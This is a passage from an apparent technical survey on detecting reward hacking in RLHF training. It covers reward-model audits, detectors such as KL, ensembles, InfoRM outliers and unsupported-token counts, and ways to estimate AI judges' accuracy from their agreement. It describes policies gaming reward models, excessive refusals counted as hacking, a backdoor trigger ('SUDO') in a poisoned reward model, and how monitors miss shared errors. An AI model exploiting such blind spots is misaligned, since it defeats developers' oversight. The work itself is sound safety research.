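Even these numbers are optimistic. With an alarm threshold at three standard errors, the average of 4,800 pairs would exceed the threshold only half the time, because chance is as likely to lower the average as to raise it. Detecting the 5% shift nine times out of ten takes about 9,800 pairs, or about 150 training steps at 64 pairs per step. A new exploit could spread well beyond 5% of responses in that time.

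Averaging also doesn't correct for the level of the rewards. If users start asking more of the questions that happen to get low rewards, the average energy score rises even if the reward model is as accurate as before. Averaging doesn't separate harmful shifts from mild ones either. A batch of 41 pairs with translated prompts would show a shift of three standard errors on average, although translation lowered accuracy by only 2 points.

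### Small changes that preserve the ranking

Later experiments use subtler alterations. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 kinds of change to the RewardBench data, each meant to preserve the meaning or at least the ranking of the two responses. The changes included adding spaces around punctuation, introducing typing errors and paraphrasing the text. The accuracy of one reward model they trained in the standard way fell from 93.6% to 78.3% on ordinary chat and from 86.6% to 65.9% on reasoning. Some of the leading models they tested fell below 50% under certain changes.

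In the benchmark's maths questions, the better response always puts the final answer in a LaTeX box, while the worse one puts it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from over 95% to as low as 73%. Such a change barely affects the content of a response, so a detector that compares topics or meanings could easily miss it.

Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. This reduced the drop in accuracy on altered chat questions from 15.3 points to 7.9, and also helped with kinds of change that the model hadn't seen in training. However, it lowered accuracy on the unaltered chat questions by about 3 points.

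*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) turns this kind of comparison into a statistical test. For each labelled pair, it calculates the reward model's confidence in the better response before and after a change to the input, and takes the difference. Confidence is more sensitive than accuracy because it can fall from 90% to 60% without changing which response ranks higher. It also depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so it avoids the energy score's problem with levels.

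The effect size is the average fall in confidence divided by the standard deviation of the falls. Suppose confidence falls by 0.05 on average over 100 pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.20. The effect size is 0.25, and the test statistic is 0.25 × √100 = 2.5. If the change had no systematic effect, each difference in confidence would be as likely to be positive as negative, so the test flips the signs at random many times and counts how often the statistic reaches 2.5. This happens in less than 1% of the random flips. With 1,000 pairs, an effect of only 0.06 would be significant at the 5% level, so a model fails only if the effect also exceeds a margin that the developer chooses.

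Zang and colleagues tested 26 reward models on the chat questions of RM-Bench, with five changes to the prompts and five to the responses. Across these 260 tests, they used a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the expected share of findings that are false.

The changes to responses did more damage than the changes to prompts, as in the 2023 experiment. Translating the responses significantly lowered the confidence of 22 models, and replacing words with synonyms did so for 20. Extra spaces around the punctuation in prompts affected only three. Zang and colleagues write that 21 of the 26 models failed on both prompts and responses, but the significance marks in their results table show that 15 failed on both and another seven failed only on responses.

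Passing the test doesn't prove that a model is robust. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 had no significant result, but its average confidence fell under all ten changes, with effect sizes of up to 0.19. A larger sample might have produced a failure.

The audit can also give some warning before training starts. Zang and colleagues picked five reward models with low risk scores and five with high ones, and used each to train two policies, one on normal prompts and responses and the other on altered ones. GPT-5 then compared the two policies' answers. Policies trained in the altered environment did worse against their counterparts when the reward model had a higher risk score, with a rank correlation of −0.881. This is encouraging, but choosing models from the two extremes tends to strengthen a correlation, and the training used the same kinds of change as the audit. The audit also needs labelled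 pairs in both original and altered form, so it is better suited to checking a reward model before use than to monitoring live traffic.

### Detecting unstable preferences from internal features

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a detector that examines individual pairs. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts a model's internal state into a much longer list of features (16,384 in this case), most of which are zero for any given text. This list is meant to make the features that change a reward model's preference easier to isolate than in the original state, where many signals overlap.

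The researchers took pairs that a reward model ranked correctly and searched for alterations that reversed the ranking. In one method, they found the words that most influenced the rewards and had GPT-4o rephrase them, for up to 15 rounds. In another, they added a warning to the better response and an endorsement to the worse one. On Anthropic's harmlessness data, rephrasing reversed 41% of the correct rankings by Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, and the added sentences reversed 36%. Inserting the trigger word "SUDO" into the prompt reversed 92.5% of the correct rankings by a model deliberately poisoned during training.

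For each pair, the detector takes the absolute difference between the two responses' feature lists and passes it to a small classifier. The classifier is trained on original and altered pairs, but checking a new pair doesn't require a label for which response is better. For the Skywork model, it identified rephrased pairs with 94.6% accuracy. The same classifier using the raw internal state achieved 50.9%, which is close to guessing.

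These results come from alterations made in the same way as the training examples. The researchers also tried new sentences with different vocabulary and used Claude instead of GPT-4o for the rephrasing, without retraining the detector. The last column of this table is an estimate that assumes bell curves of equal width, as in the batching calculation:

| Alteration | Accuracy | AUROC | Estimated share caught at a 1% false-alarm rate |
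|---|---|---|---|
| Added sentences, familiar wording | 93.9% | 98.4% | 76% |
| Added sentences, new wording | 83.1% | 97.5% | 67% |
| Rephrasing by GPT-4o (familiar) | 94.6% | 98.8% | 81% |
| Rephrasing by Claude (new) | 72.5% | 89.6% | 29% |

On the new sentences, accuracy fell by 11 points but the AUROC hardly changed. The detector still ranked altered pairs above normal ones, but its threshold was in the wrong place. A developer could correct that with a few examples of the new sentences. With Claude's rephrasing, the ranking got worse, so moving the threshold would help less. Under the same assumption, and with equal numbers of normal and altered pairs, the best possible threshold would give about 81% accuracy.

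The altered examples also included only pairs whose ranking had been reversed, and the classifier compared them with untouched originals, so it could learn to recognise rephrased text in general. The results don't show how often it would wrongly flag a harmless paraphrase, which matters because users and policies often reword things.

Detecting a reversed ranking is also easier than repairing it. For the Skywork model, a learned correction to the rewards restored 81.3% of the rankings reversed by added sentences but only 20.5% of those reversed by GPT-4o's rephrasing, so a developer will often still need a trusted label after a detector flags a ranking.

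### Without a policy in training

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose the alterations, and nothing was being optimized against the reward model. Training pushes a policy toward whatever gets a high reward. This particularly affects the energy score, which flags a pair of responses when both rewards are low. If both rewards rise by 3 points, the energy score falls by 3 and the pair looks more normal, whether the responses have improved or the policy has learned to exploit the reward model.

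A fixed test can also miss rare errors that training would amplify. Suppose a reward model greatly overrates one response in 10,000. A test on 1,000 random responses has a 90% chance of including none of these. A policy that writes 64 responses per step will produce about six of them by chance in 1,000 steps. Each one that earns a high reward makes similar responses more likely. Wu and colleagues expect policies to exploit the kind of weakness they found. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* proposes monitoring the unstable features during policy training as future work.

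Tests on a frozen reward model can measure a detector's misses and false alarms, but not its lead time, because the tests involve no policy whose quality could start to fall.

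## Experiments: training a model against a reward model

To measure a detector's lead time, researchers need a training run in which quality eventually falls, and need to know when the fall began. Having people grade every stage of a run is too slow and expensive, so most studies simulate the graders. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced the usual design. A large reward model, the gold model, stands in for the human annotators and labels pairs of responses. Researchers train a smaller reward model, the proxy, on those labels. They then train the policy on the proxy's scores alone, while recording the gold model's scores for the policy's responses.

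At first both scores rise. If training goes on long enough, the gold score peaks and then falls while the proxy score keeps rising. The peak marks the start of overoptimization. Gold scores are easy to compute, so researchers can calculate them often enough to locate the peak precisely.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, used a typical version of this setup. They trained a gold model, built on Llama3-8B, on 57,000 preference pairs and used it to relabel 30,000 examples for the proxies. The proxies had 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, and the policy was Alpaca-7B. Most of the existing training methods they tried led to overoptimization. In a separate test with only 20,000 examples, the proxy was less accurate and overoptimization began earlier.

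Dai and colleagues point out that a gold model is more consistent than human raters. It may also share some of the proxy's errors, which cannot be detected from its scores. For a more realistic run, they trained a proxy on the original preference data and had GPT-4o compare the policy's answers with those of the starting model. The proxy's reward rose throughout. With standard reinforcement learning, the policy won 50.8% of comparisons at step 79 and 46.8% at step 158. Two checkpoints are too few to measure lead time, because quality could have started to fall at almost any point before step 158.

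### Distance from the starting policy

The simplest measure of shift in these experiments is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the current policy π and the starting policy π₀:

KL = average of [log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x)], over responses y written by π.

The KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting policy is zero when the two are identical. It requires no labels, and developers who penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point already calculate it.

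KL measures how far the policy has moved but not whether the movement helped. Suppose a policy starts out writing four kinds of answer equally often: correct, vague, flattering and off-topic. The KL is log 4, or about 1.39, whether training makes every answer correct or makes every answer flattering.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that the gold score follows a regular curve during reinforcement learning. With d = √KL, the gain in gold score is roughly

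R(d) = d × (α − β log d),

where α and β depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak comes at a KL of about 20. If β is 0.3 instead, it comes at about 106. A KL of 60 would be well past the peak for one proxy and well before it for the other. A developer could use the formula to set an alarm threshold, but estimating α and β takes gold scores or trusted labels from a comparable run.

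A KL penalty doesn't solve this problem. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that it affected the gold score much as stopping training earlier did. Dai and colleagues tried several penalty strengths and still saw overoptimization at smaller KL distances than their own method reached without overoptimizing. The same KL distance can therefore be harmful or harmless, depending on which direction the policy moves.

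The proxy's reward is no better as a threshold. Among other methods, Dai and colleagues tested constrained PPO, which uses preliminary runs to find the reward at which the gold score starts to fall, then holds the reward near that value. The reward stayed near its target, but the gold score kept changing.

KL rises from the first update, so it always rises before quality falls, but it also rises in healthy runs. Neither study tested a KL threshold as an alarm or measured how early it would give warning.

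### Shrinking differences between rewards

Shift can also show up in the rewards themselves. *MetaRM* (Dou et al., 2024) describes how a reward model becomes less able to tell responses apart as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. The differences between the rewards for responses to the same prompt cluster near zero. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a difference of 2.0 means 88% confidence that the higher-scoring response is better, while a difference of 0.2 means only 55%.

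A developer can monitor this without labels by sampling several responses to each prompt and logging the spread of their rewards. A narrow spread can also have a harmless cause, since the policy may have started to write nearly identical responses. Comparing the texts would help distinguish the two cases. The spread can also stay wide while the policy exploits an error in the reward model, if only some responses contain the exploit and the reward model confidently overrates them.

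Small differences in reward matter because many reinforcement learning methods subtract the average reward from each reward and divide the result by the spread of the rewards. Two responses with rewards of 1.00 and 1.02 then affect the policy as strongly as two with rewards of 1 and 3. If the reward model can no longer distinguish good responses from bad ones, the updates are just as large but mostly follow noise.

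Dou and colleagues counter the shrinking spread of rewards by retraining the reward model to spread out the rewards of current responses while still fitting the original comparisons. The shrinking spread distinguishes a shifted policy from an unshifted one, but this doesn't establish how much advance warning it gives.

### Ensembles and learned uncertainty

An ensemble consists of several reward models trained on the same task from different random starting points or different samples of data. In 2023, Coste and colleagues used disagreement among the members to make training more cautious. Worst-case optimization gives the policy the lowest reward that any member assigns. Uncertainty-weighted optimization gives it the members' average reward minus a multiple of the variance among their rewards.

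Coste and colleagues found that both methods reduced overoptimization in simulated runs. Eisenstein and colleagues also found, in *Helping or Herding?*, that ensembles reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it, because all members sometimes made the same mistake. Ensembles did better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning.

With five reward models and a variance weight of 0.5, the calculation could look like this:

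| Response | Five rewards | Average | Variance | Reward after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padded answer that all five overrate | 3.0, 3.1, 2.9, 3.0, 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.004 | 2.998 |
| Good but unusual answer | 1.0, 2.0, 1.5, 0.5, 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 |

The penalty barely affects the padded answer, and the lowest of its five rewards is still 2.9. A check for high variance would flag the good answer instead. Training rewards a policy for exploiting errors that all ensemble members share.

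Dai and colleagues tested both methods with four reward models that differed only in their random seeds, the arrangement Eisenstein and colleagues found weaker. In the simulated runs, these ensembles did not reliably prevent overoptimization. In the run that GPT-4o graded, the worst-case method was fairly stable, with the trained model winning 53.2% of comparisons with the starting model at step 79 and 51.8% at step 158. Dai and colleagues used the ensembles only to adjust the reward, so these results don't show when an alarm based on disagreement would have gone off.

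A single reward model can also learn to estimate its own uncertainty. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a model, PURM, that outputs a bell curve of possible rewards for each response, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, instead of a single reward. PURM learns μ and σ from ordinary comparisons between two responses by averaging the Bradley–Terry probability over both responses' curves. The curves tend to widen when the model predicts a comparison wrongly and to narrow when it predicts correctly.

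Sun and colleagues don't use σ directly as the uncertainty. They measure how much a response's curve overlaps with the curves of many other responses and take the average. The overlap of two curves is

√(2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²)) × exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(σ₁² + σ₂²))).

If the means are 2 points apart, the overlap is 0.61 when both standard deviations are 1, and 0.14 when both are 0.5.

Sun and colleagues compared PURM with an ensemble of five reward models on ordinary chat data and on five unfamiliar datasets, which covered mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese. PURM's uncertainty was higher on the unfamiliar data, while the ensemble's was about the same on all the datasets. They also reversed some of the preferences in the training data. PURM's uncertainty rose until half were reversed and then fell, because the labels became more consistent again once most of them were reversed.

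However, the overlap measure can treat a rare reward exploit as certain. Suppose most responses have a mean reward of 1 and an exploit has a mean of 6, all with a standard deviation of 1. The exploit's overlap with each of the others is only 0.04, so it counts as one of the most certain responses. PURM would flag it only if its reward distribution were also very wide. If the exploit spreads until most responses get a reward near 6, their overlap rises again, but by then the policy has already learned the exploit.

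During reinforcement learning, Sun and colleagues subtracted a multiple of PURM's uncertainty from the reward. With a standard reward model, the policy's win rate peaked around step 600 and then declined. With PURM, it improved for longer and reached a higher peak. This suggests the penalty is useful, but the tests of the uncertainty itself used fixed datasets, so they measured how well it separates shifted data from familiar data, not how early it would warn of a decline during training.

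### Tokens that the reward data do not support

KL compares the policy with its own starting point, but for a labeller it is more relevant to compare the policy with the responses that the reward model learned from. Dai and colleagues make this comparison one token at a time. Their reward model outputs both the usual score and a prediction of the next token in its training data. Training minimises the ordinary preference loss plus 0.01 times the next-token loss. Adding the second output barely changed the accuracy of the scores.

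In theory, a token is unsupported if its probability in the reward data is zero, given the text before it. Language models almost never assign a probability of exactly zero, so Dai and colleagues count a token as unsupported if its predicted probability is below 0.0001. They count a response as unsupported if it contains at least one such token.

To test the marking, they collected the policy's responses throughout training and paired each with the starting model's response to the same prompt. They then checked whether the proxy and the gold model preferred the same response. The experiment had three runs with different random seeds:

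| Run | Agreement on supported responses | Agreement on unsupported responses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.9% | 58.1% | 17.8 points |
| 2 | 71.6% | 62.3% | 9.3 points |
| 3 | 74.8% | 59.0% | 15.8 points |

The paper's main text includes only the first of the three runs, which has the largest difference; the average across all three is 14.3 points. The proxy was still clearly less reliable on unsupported responses in every run, and it was about as accurate on supported ones as on its test data.

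The detector's mark is a weak guide to the proxy's individual errors. If 20% of responses were unsupported, then by the first run's figures the proxy would rank about 28% of all pairs wrongly, and fewer than a third of those errors would involve an unsupported response. The proxy is also right about most of the responses that the detector marks. The share of marked responses is therefore more useful for monitoring a whole run.

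That share rose as training continued. In the runs with overoptimization, the average number of unsupported tokens per response also rose sharply. Some of this increase could come from longer responses, since standard reinforcement learning pushed responses towards the 512-token limit. If one token in 2,000 falls below the threshold by chance, about 10% of 200-token responses contain at least one, compared with 22% of 500-token responses. Dividing the number of unsupported tokens by the total number of tokens would remove this effect.

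Dai and colleagues also changed the training method, which gives stronger evidence that the unsupported tokens contribute to the problem. Reinforcement learning estimates the future reward that each token will lead to. Their method, Behavior-Supported Policy Optization (BSPO), replaces this estimate with a very low value, −15, for unsupported tokens and uses the usual rule for supported ones. They prove that, under idealised assumptions, training converges to the best policy that uses only supported tokens.

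With BSPO, the number of unsupported tokens stayed low and the gold score kept rising for all three proxies. In the run that GPT-4o graded, the policy beat the starting model in 57.5% of comparisons at step 79 and 61.5% at step 158. Thresholds from 0.0001 to 0.000001 worked well. Gold scores improved more slowly at 0.001 and at 0.0000001, probably because the higher threshold flags too many ordinary tokens and the lower one misses unfamiliar ones.

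The method depends on what the reward data covers, as a distance in embedding space does. If users send a new kind of prompt, the reward data may not support any response to it. Dai and colleagues leave this case to future work. They show that unsupported tokens and overoptimization increase together, but they don't set an alarm threshold or measure how far one precedes the other.

### Outliers in a compressed representation

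Many new tokens are harmless, because a policy can improve by using words that rarely appear in the reward data. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, try to ignore such changes. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each response into a list of 128 or 256 numbers, from which a small network calculates the reward.

The compression uses an information bottleneck, a training method that makes it costly to keep information. For each response, the model outputs a bell curve for every number in the list, and training minimises

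preference loss + β × (KL divergence of these curves from standard bell curves).

If all responses had the same standard bell curves, the second term would be zero, but the list would contain no information about the responses. Training therefore favors moving a curve only if this helps the model predict which response people prefer. Setting β to 0.1 worked best. A larger value risks removing useful information along with the irrelevant information.

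To build the detector, Miao and colleagues compress the starting model's responses and calculate their mean and covariance. During training, they also compress the policy's new responses and measure each one's squared Mahalanobis distance from that mean. A response counts as an outlier if its p-value is below 0.01. When each compressed response has 128 numbers, this corresponds to a squared distance above about 168. The alarm signal is the share of the policy's responses that are outliers.

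If the bell-curve assumption holds, about 1% of the starting model's own responses are outliers, and a batch of 64 would contain four or more outliers only 0.4% of the time. An alarm set at four outliers would still go off in about four of every 1,000 steps with no distribution shift, so a developer would need a larger sample, a higher threshold or one of the sequential tests described earlier.

The real false-alarm rate could be higher. Miao and colleagues remove extreme responses from the reference sample to bring it closer to a bell curve, which also makes the remaining sample look less variable. They also apply a transformation that makes outliers easier to distinguish. Both steps are further reasons to check the threshold on held-out responses from the starting model.

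### How well the outlier share tracks reward hacking

Miao and colleagues tested the idea with four policies, Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, on 15 datasets. GPT-4 labelled a trained policy's response as hacked if it was highly repetitive, refused a harmless request out of excessive caution, or strayed far from the question. In all 60 combinations of policy and dataset, the hacked responses lay much further from the starting model's responses than the other trained responses did. Those other responses stayed close to the starting model's even though training had changed the policy. So the distance, unlike KL, seems to distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones.

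The evidence is mainly plots, without miss rates or false-alarm rates, and it depends on GPT-4's three criteria. A confident answer with an invented citation might meet none of them and be counted as normal. If the annotators never checked citations, the bottleneck might also discard the feature that would reveal the invented citation.

The results also depended on the distance metric. For Llama2-7B on one dataset, only Mahalanobis distance clearly separated hacked responses from normal ones. The two groups overlapped heavily under Euclidean distance, and cosine distance was near zero for all responses.

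Ordinary reward models' internal representations were more scattered than InfoRM's, and outliers did not reliably correspond to hacked responses. Miao and colleagues conclude that the detector works only with InfoRM's representation. A developer therefore can't apply the detector directly to an existing reward model, but can train InfoRM as a separate monitor. Miao and colleagues in effect did this when they used InfoRM to track policies trained against an ordinary reward model.

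In those runs, the outlier share stayed low at first and then rose sharply. Miao and colleagues tracked it for all four policies on three datasets, and for Llama2-7B on all 15. The policies' win rates, again judged by GPT-4, fell late in training. The two trends are consistent with each other, but they do not report how many steps separated the rise in outliers from the start of the fall in win rates.

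An early-stopping experiment comes closer to testing the detector as an alarm. In runs with Llama2-7B on two datasets, the outlier share determined when to stop training against an ordinary reward model. The resulting policy did substantially better than one trained to the end, and also better than one trained with a KL penalty. The alarm must therefore have come early enough to prevent much of the damage, but it could still have come after quality peaked, since stopping shortly after the peak also beats continuing to the end.

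The distance can also serve as a penalty during training. Adding it to InfoRM improved the policies further and kept the outlier share low. That low share is not independent evidence of success, because training directly discouraged outliers; the improvement in GPT-4's comparisons is better evidence. BSPO's count of unsupported tokens has the same limitation. Once training penalises a signal, the policy may learn to keep it low while its answers get worse in other ways, so developers who use one detector as a penalty need a different one to monitor the policy.

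### Predicting the reward model's features

InfoRM requires a specially trained reward model. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, describe a detector that works with an existing one, as long as the developer can read its internal states. A small predictor network learns to reproduce the reward model's internal features for typical responses. When it meets an unfamiliar response, its predictions should be less accurate. If T(x, y) are the real features and P(x, y) the predicted ones, the novelty score is

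‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖².

The method, called caution, subtracts a multiple of this score from the reward. The predictor needs only prompts and the policy's responses, not preference labels.

Yu and colleagues tested it on best-of-N selection, where the policy writes N answers and the reward model picks one. This shifts the distribution of chosen answers without changing the policy. If no two answers get the same reward, the KL divergence between chosen and ordinary answers is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 5.2 for N = 512. The divergence grows with N, so selection with a larger N more strongly favors answers that the reward model scores too highly.

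The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the predictor learned from its answers to training questions from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The table shows the share of correct answers:

| Test questions | Reward alone, best N | Reward alone, N = 512 | Reward and novelty, N = 512 | Novelty alone, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500, harder mathematics | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
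| BigBench-Hard, varied reasoning | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the novelty score prevented most of the decline caused by selecting among more answers. On the harder datasets, choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward worked best, evidently because the reward model was so unreliable there that including its score made the choice worse.

Some of the gain may come from the format of the answers. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the reward model gave a very high score to a long, wrong answer that lacked the required final line, while the novelty score favoured a short, correct answer in the right format. The predictor was trained on many answers in that format, so it may be better at detecting missing final lines than errors in reasoning.

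Making the predictor more accurate did not improve detection. The larger predictors had about half the prediction error of the small ones, but final accuracy on GSM8K was 78% to 80% with them, compared with 81% to 82% with the small ones. The larger predictors probably learned to predict the features of unfamiliar answers too. The choice of features also mattered. When the target features came from a random network instead of the reward model, final accuracy never exceeded 74.9%.

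During reinforcement learning, a predictor trained on the policy's early responses would have the same problem as KL, because better answers can also be unfamiliar. Yu and colleagues measured how well the score improves selection. They did not train a policy against the reward, so they did not measure how far in advance the score gives warning.

The policy's hidden states may provide another signal. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) defines a state's energy as the sum of the absolute values of its entries, and energy loss as the drop in this sum between the input and output of the policy's final layer. Energy loss rises gradually during reinforcement learning, and the paper links an excessive rise to reward hacking. Measuring it requires neither labels nor access to the reward model's internal states. But because energy loss also rises in normal training, a developer would have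 to decide how much is excessive, and the link to hacking does not establish that the excessive rise comes early enough to serve as a warning.

### When distance and uncertainty disagree

Most of these detectors assume that a reward model is more reliable on responses close to its training data. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report an apparent counterexample in *Pessimism's Paradox*. They first trained Qwen3-14B with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. A setting called β controls how strongly DPO keeps the policy near its starting point. They then trained the resulting policies on GSM8K questions, using the average score of three small reward models as the reward.

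| DPO setting (β) | Distance from the reward data | Disagreement among the reward models | Accumulated gap between reward and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 0.175 | 1.80 | 31.1 |
| 1.000 | In between | 2.03 | 43.0 |
| 2.379 | 0.163 | 2.09 | 145.8 |

The policy trained with the most conservative DPO setting was closest to the reward data, yet the reward models' scores differed most on its responses. It also showed the most reward hacking by the paper's measure.

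The correlations behind this claim are all +1 or −1, but each is computed from only three settings of one policy on one task. Three unrelated values fall into a particular order by chance one time in six, so a rank-order test on three points cannot produce the reported significance levels, including p < 0.05 for the link with hacking.

The two signals also come from different stages. Sahoo and colleagues measured distance after DPO but before the second round of training, and they list the average disagreement among the second round's results. The policies could have changed in between. The paper is also inconsistent about the distances. Its measurements show that the cautious policy's responses were closer to the reward data, but its conclusion describes them as further away.

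The measure of hacking would also be unreliable in a run whose first evaluation contained no correct answers. It divides both the reward and the accuracy by their starting values, then adds up the gap wherever the reward has grown more than the accuracy. In such a run, the formula would divide later accuracies by about 0.0000001, which could make the gap very negative, and the sum leaves out negative values. This could explain why the gap fell as low as −3 million for the policy with the lowest β.

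Still, distance and disagreement can differ, because Sahoo and colleagues measured distance from the average of the reward data. A response can be close to that average but far from every example, and reward models may well disagree about it. To find out whether this happens during training, a developer could log both signals for the same responses at every step, along with a trusted measure of quality. Sahoo and colleagues ranked the start of hacking only as earliest, middle or latest across the three settings, and they did not measure how far in advance either signal changed.

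## Experiments: weak labellers whose accuracy changes

Developers who combine several weak labellers need to know how accurate each one is, and that can change as new data arrive. Snorkel estimates accuracies from how often the labellers agree, and the same method can track them over time without trusted labels, as long as the labellers don't make the same mistakes.

### Accuracy from agreement

Suppose three labellers mark responses as good (+1) or bad (−1). Half of the responses are good, each labeller is equally accurate on good and bad ones, and the labellers make their mistakes independently. If pᵢ is the accuracy of labeller i, labellers 1 and 2 agree when both are right or both are wrong:

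agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Let C₁₂ be 2 × agreement − 1. Substituting and factorising gives

C₁₂ = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1).

One pair of labellers gives one equation with two unknowns. Three labellers form three pairs, which is enough to solve for each accuracy:

2p₁ − 1 = √(C₁₂ × C₁₃ / C₂₃).

With true accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, labellers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of responses, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The values of C are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The formula gives √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8, so p₁ is 90%, which is correct. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement rates, so the developer also has to assume that the labellers are better than chance.

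The formula can also be wrong when labellers are not equally accurate on good and bad responses. If each labeller is right on 95% of good responses and 65% of bad ones, its overall accuracy is 80%, but the formula gives 84%.

A shared error does much more damage. Suppose the policy discovers a kind of response that fools all three labellers, and 20% of its responses are soon of this kind. On the other 80%, nothing has changed. The labellers now agree more often, because they always agree on the responses that fool them:

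| | Labeller 1 | Labeller 2 | Labeller 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before, true and estimated | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| True accuracy after | 72% | 64% | 56% |
| Estimated accuracy after | 91% | 85% | 78% |

Every estimated accuracy rises while every true accuracy falls, so a developer who relied on these estimates would trust the labellers more as they became less reliable.

Labellers can also make mistakes on the same items because those items are hard. If half the items are hard, and three labellers are each right on all the easy items and 60% of the hard ones, each labeller is 80% accurate, but the formula estimates 86%.

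### How independent are real judges?

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured shared errors among AI judges that chose the better of two responses. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each. The average correlation ρ between two judges' errors was 0.206. They convert this into an effective number of independent judges:

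n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) ≈ 3.5.

More accurate judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91–93% accurate on one benchmark, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Two of them made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. For three judges with 92% accuracy and this correlation, the agreement formula would give an estimated accuracy of about 97%, which implies an error rate of 3% instead of the true 8%.

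Using frontier judges from different companies did not help much, since their errors were about as correlated as those of three Gemini models. Mixing strong and weak judges helped more. The average error correlation between a frontier judge and a small open-weight one was only 0.07, so a mixed panel should suit the agreement method better.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) describes a way to separate errors that judges share because an item is difficult from errors they share for other reasons. It uses 1,000 items with trusted labels to estimate each judge's error rates, grouping the items by how much the panel disagrees about them. It then simulates judges with those error rates that vote independently. If the real majority is less accurate than the simulated one, the judges share errors that difficulty doesn't explain.

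Hossain and colleagues also created a failure that no agreement-based monitor could detect, because they left the judges' votes unchanged and reversed up to 20% of the reference labels. They chose pairs where judges with a strong position bias (a tendency to favour the first or second response) already supported the other answer. Of the pairs on which at least 75% of judges agreed, the majority was right on about 90% when 5% of labels were reversed and 79% when 20% were. Even the correlation they calculated using the labels was misleading, because it fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and made the judges look more independent. They recommend checking a panel against about 100 trusted labels.

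### How far back to look

Agreement between labellers has to be averaged over many items, and a labeller's accuracy may change in the meantime. *An Adaptive Method for Weak Supervision with Drifting Data* (Mazzetto, Esfandiarpoor and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem for labellers that choose between two labels and make independent errors. At each step, one unlabelled item arrives, every labeller votes on it, and the algorithm estimates the labellers' current accuracies from the last r items.

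A short window gives noisy estimates, while a long one includes outdated votes. With n labellers, Mazzetto and colleagues prove that the error in every C is at most

√(2 ln(n(n − 1)/δ) / r) + 12 × (total change in accuracy within the window),

with probability at least 1 − δ. The total adds up, step by step, the largest change in any labeller's accuracy. For three labellers, a δ of 0.1 and accuracies that drift by one percentage point per 1,000 items, the bound is:

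| Window | Sampling error | Drift error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 items | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| 512 items | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 2,048 items | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 8,192 items | 0.03 | 0.98 | 1.01 |

The best window here is around 512 items, but the developer can't calculate this in advance because the drift is unknown. The algorithm instead starts with a window of one item and keeps doubling it. After each doubling, it compares the values of C from the shorter and longer windows. If sampling error could explain the difference, it doubles the window again. A larger difference suggests that the older half of the longer window contains votes from before a change, so the algorithm keeps the shorter window.

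Mazzetto and colleagues prove that the error in the resulting accuracy estimates is at most a constant factor times the bound for the best window. The factor grows quickly as labellers' accuracy approaches chance, and it is too large to give useful error bars. Even if all labellers are at least 80% accurate, an error of 0.01 in C could, by the theorem, lead to an error of 28 percentage points in a labeller's estimated accuracy.

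A sudden shortening of the window can serve as an alarm. With three labellers and the settings from the experiments, the algorithm stops doubling the window when windows of r and 2r items differ by more than about 3.6/√r. If one labeller falls from 90% to 60% accuracy while another stays at 90%, the average difference first exceeds this threshold after about 240 items, or about 4 training steps at 64 responses per step. If the fall is from 90% to 80%, it takes about 2,000 items, or about 32 steps. But the guarantee applies to each step separately. With a δ of 0.1, the estimates could be wrong at 100 of every 1,000 steps, so a developer would need to control false alarms over the whole run.

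In a simulation with 20,000 items and three periods, two labellers were 90% accurate and the third was 60% accurate, with a different weak labeller in each period. The algorithm shortened its window after both changes, with some delay, and then recovered good estimates.

In one test, six image classifiers that detected attributes such as spots voted on whether a photograph showed a horse or sheep, or a giraffe or bobcat. Every 4,000 images, the common species in each group became the rare one, and vice versa. Weighting the votes by adaptive estimates of the classifiers' accuracy gave 62.5% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for the best fixed window and 60.6% for a simple majority vote. Weights based on all past data were outdated and gave only 55.5%, which was worse than not weighting the votes.

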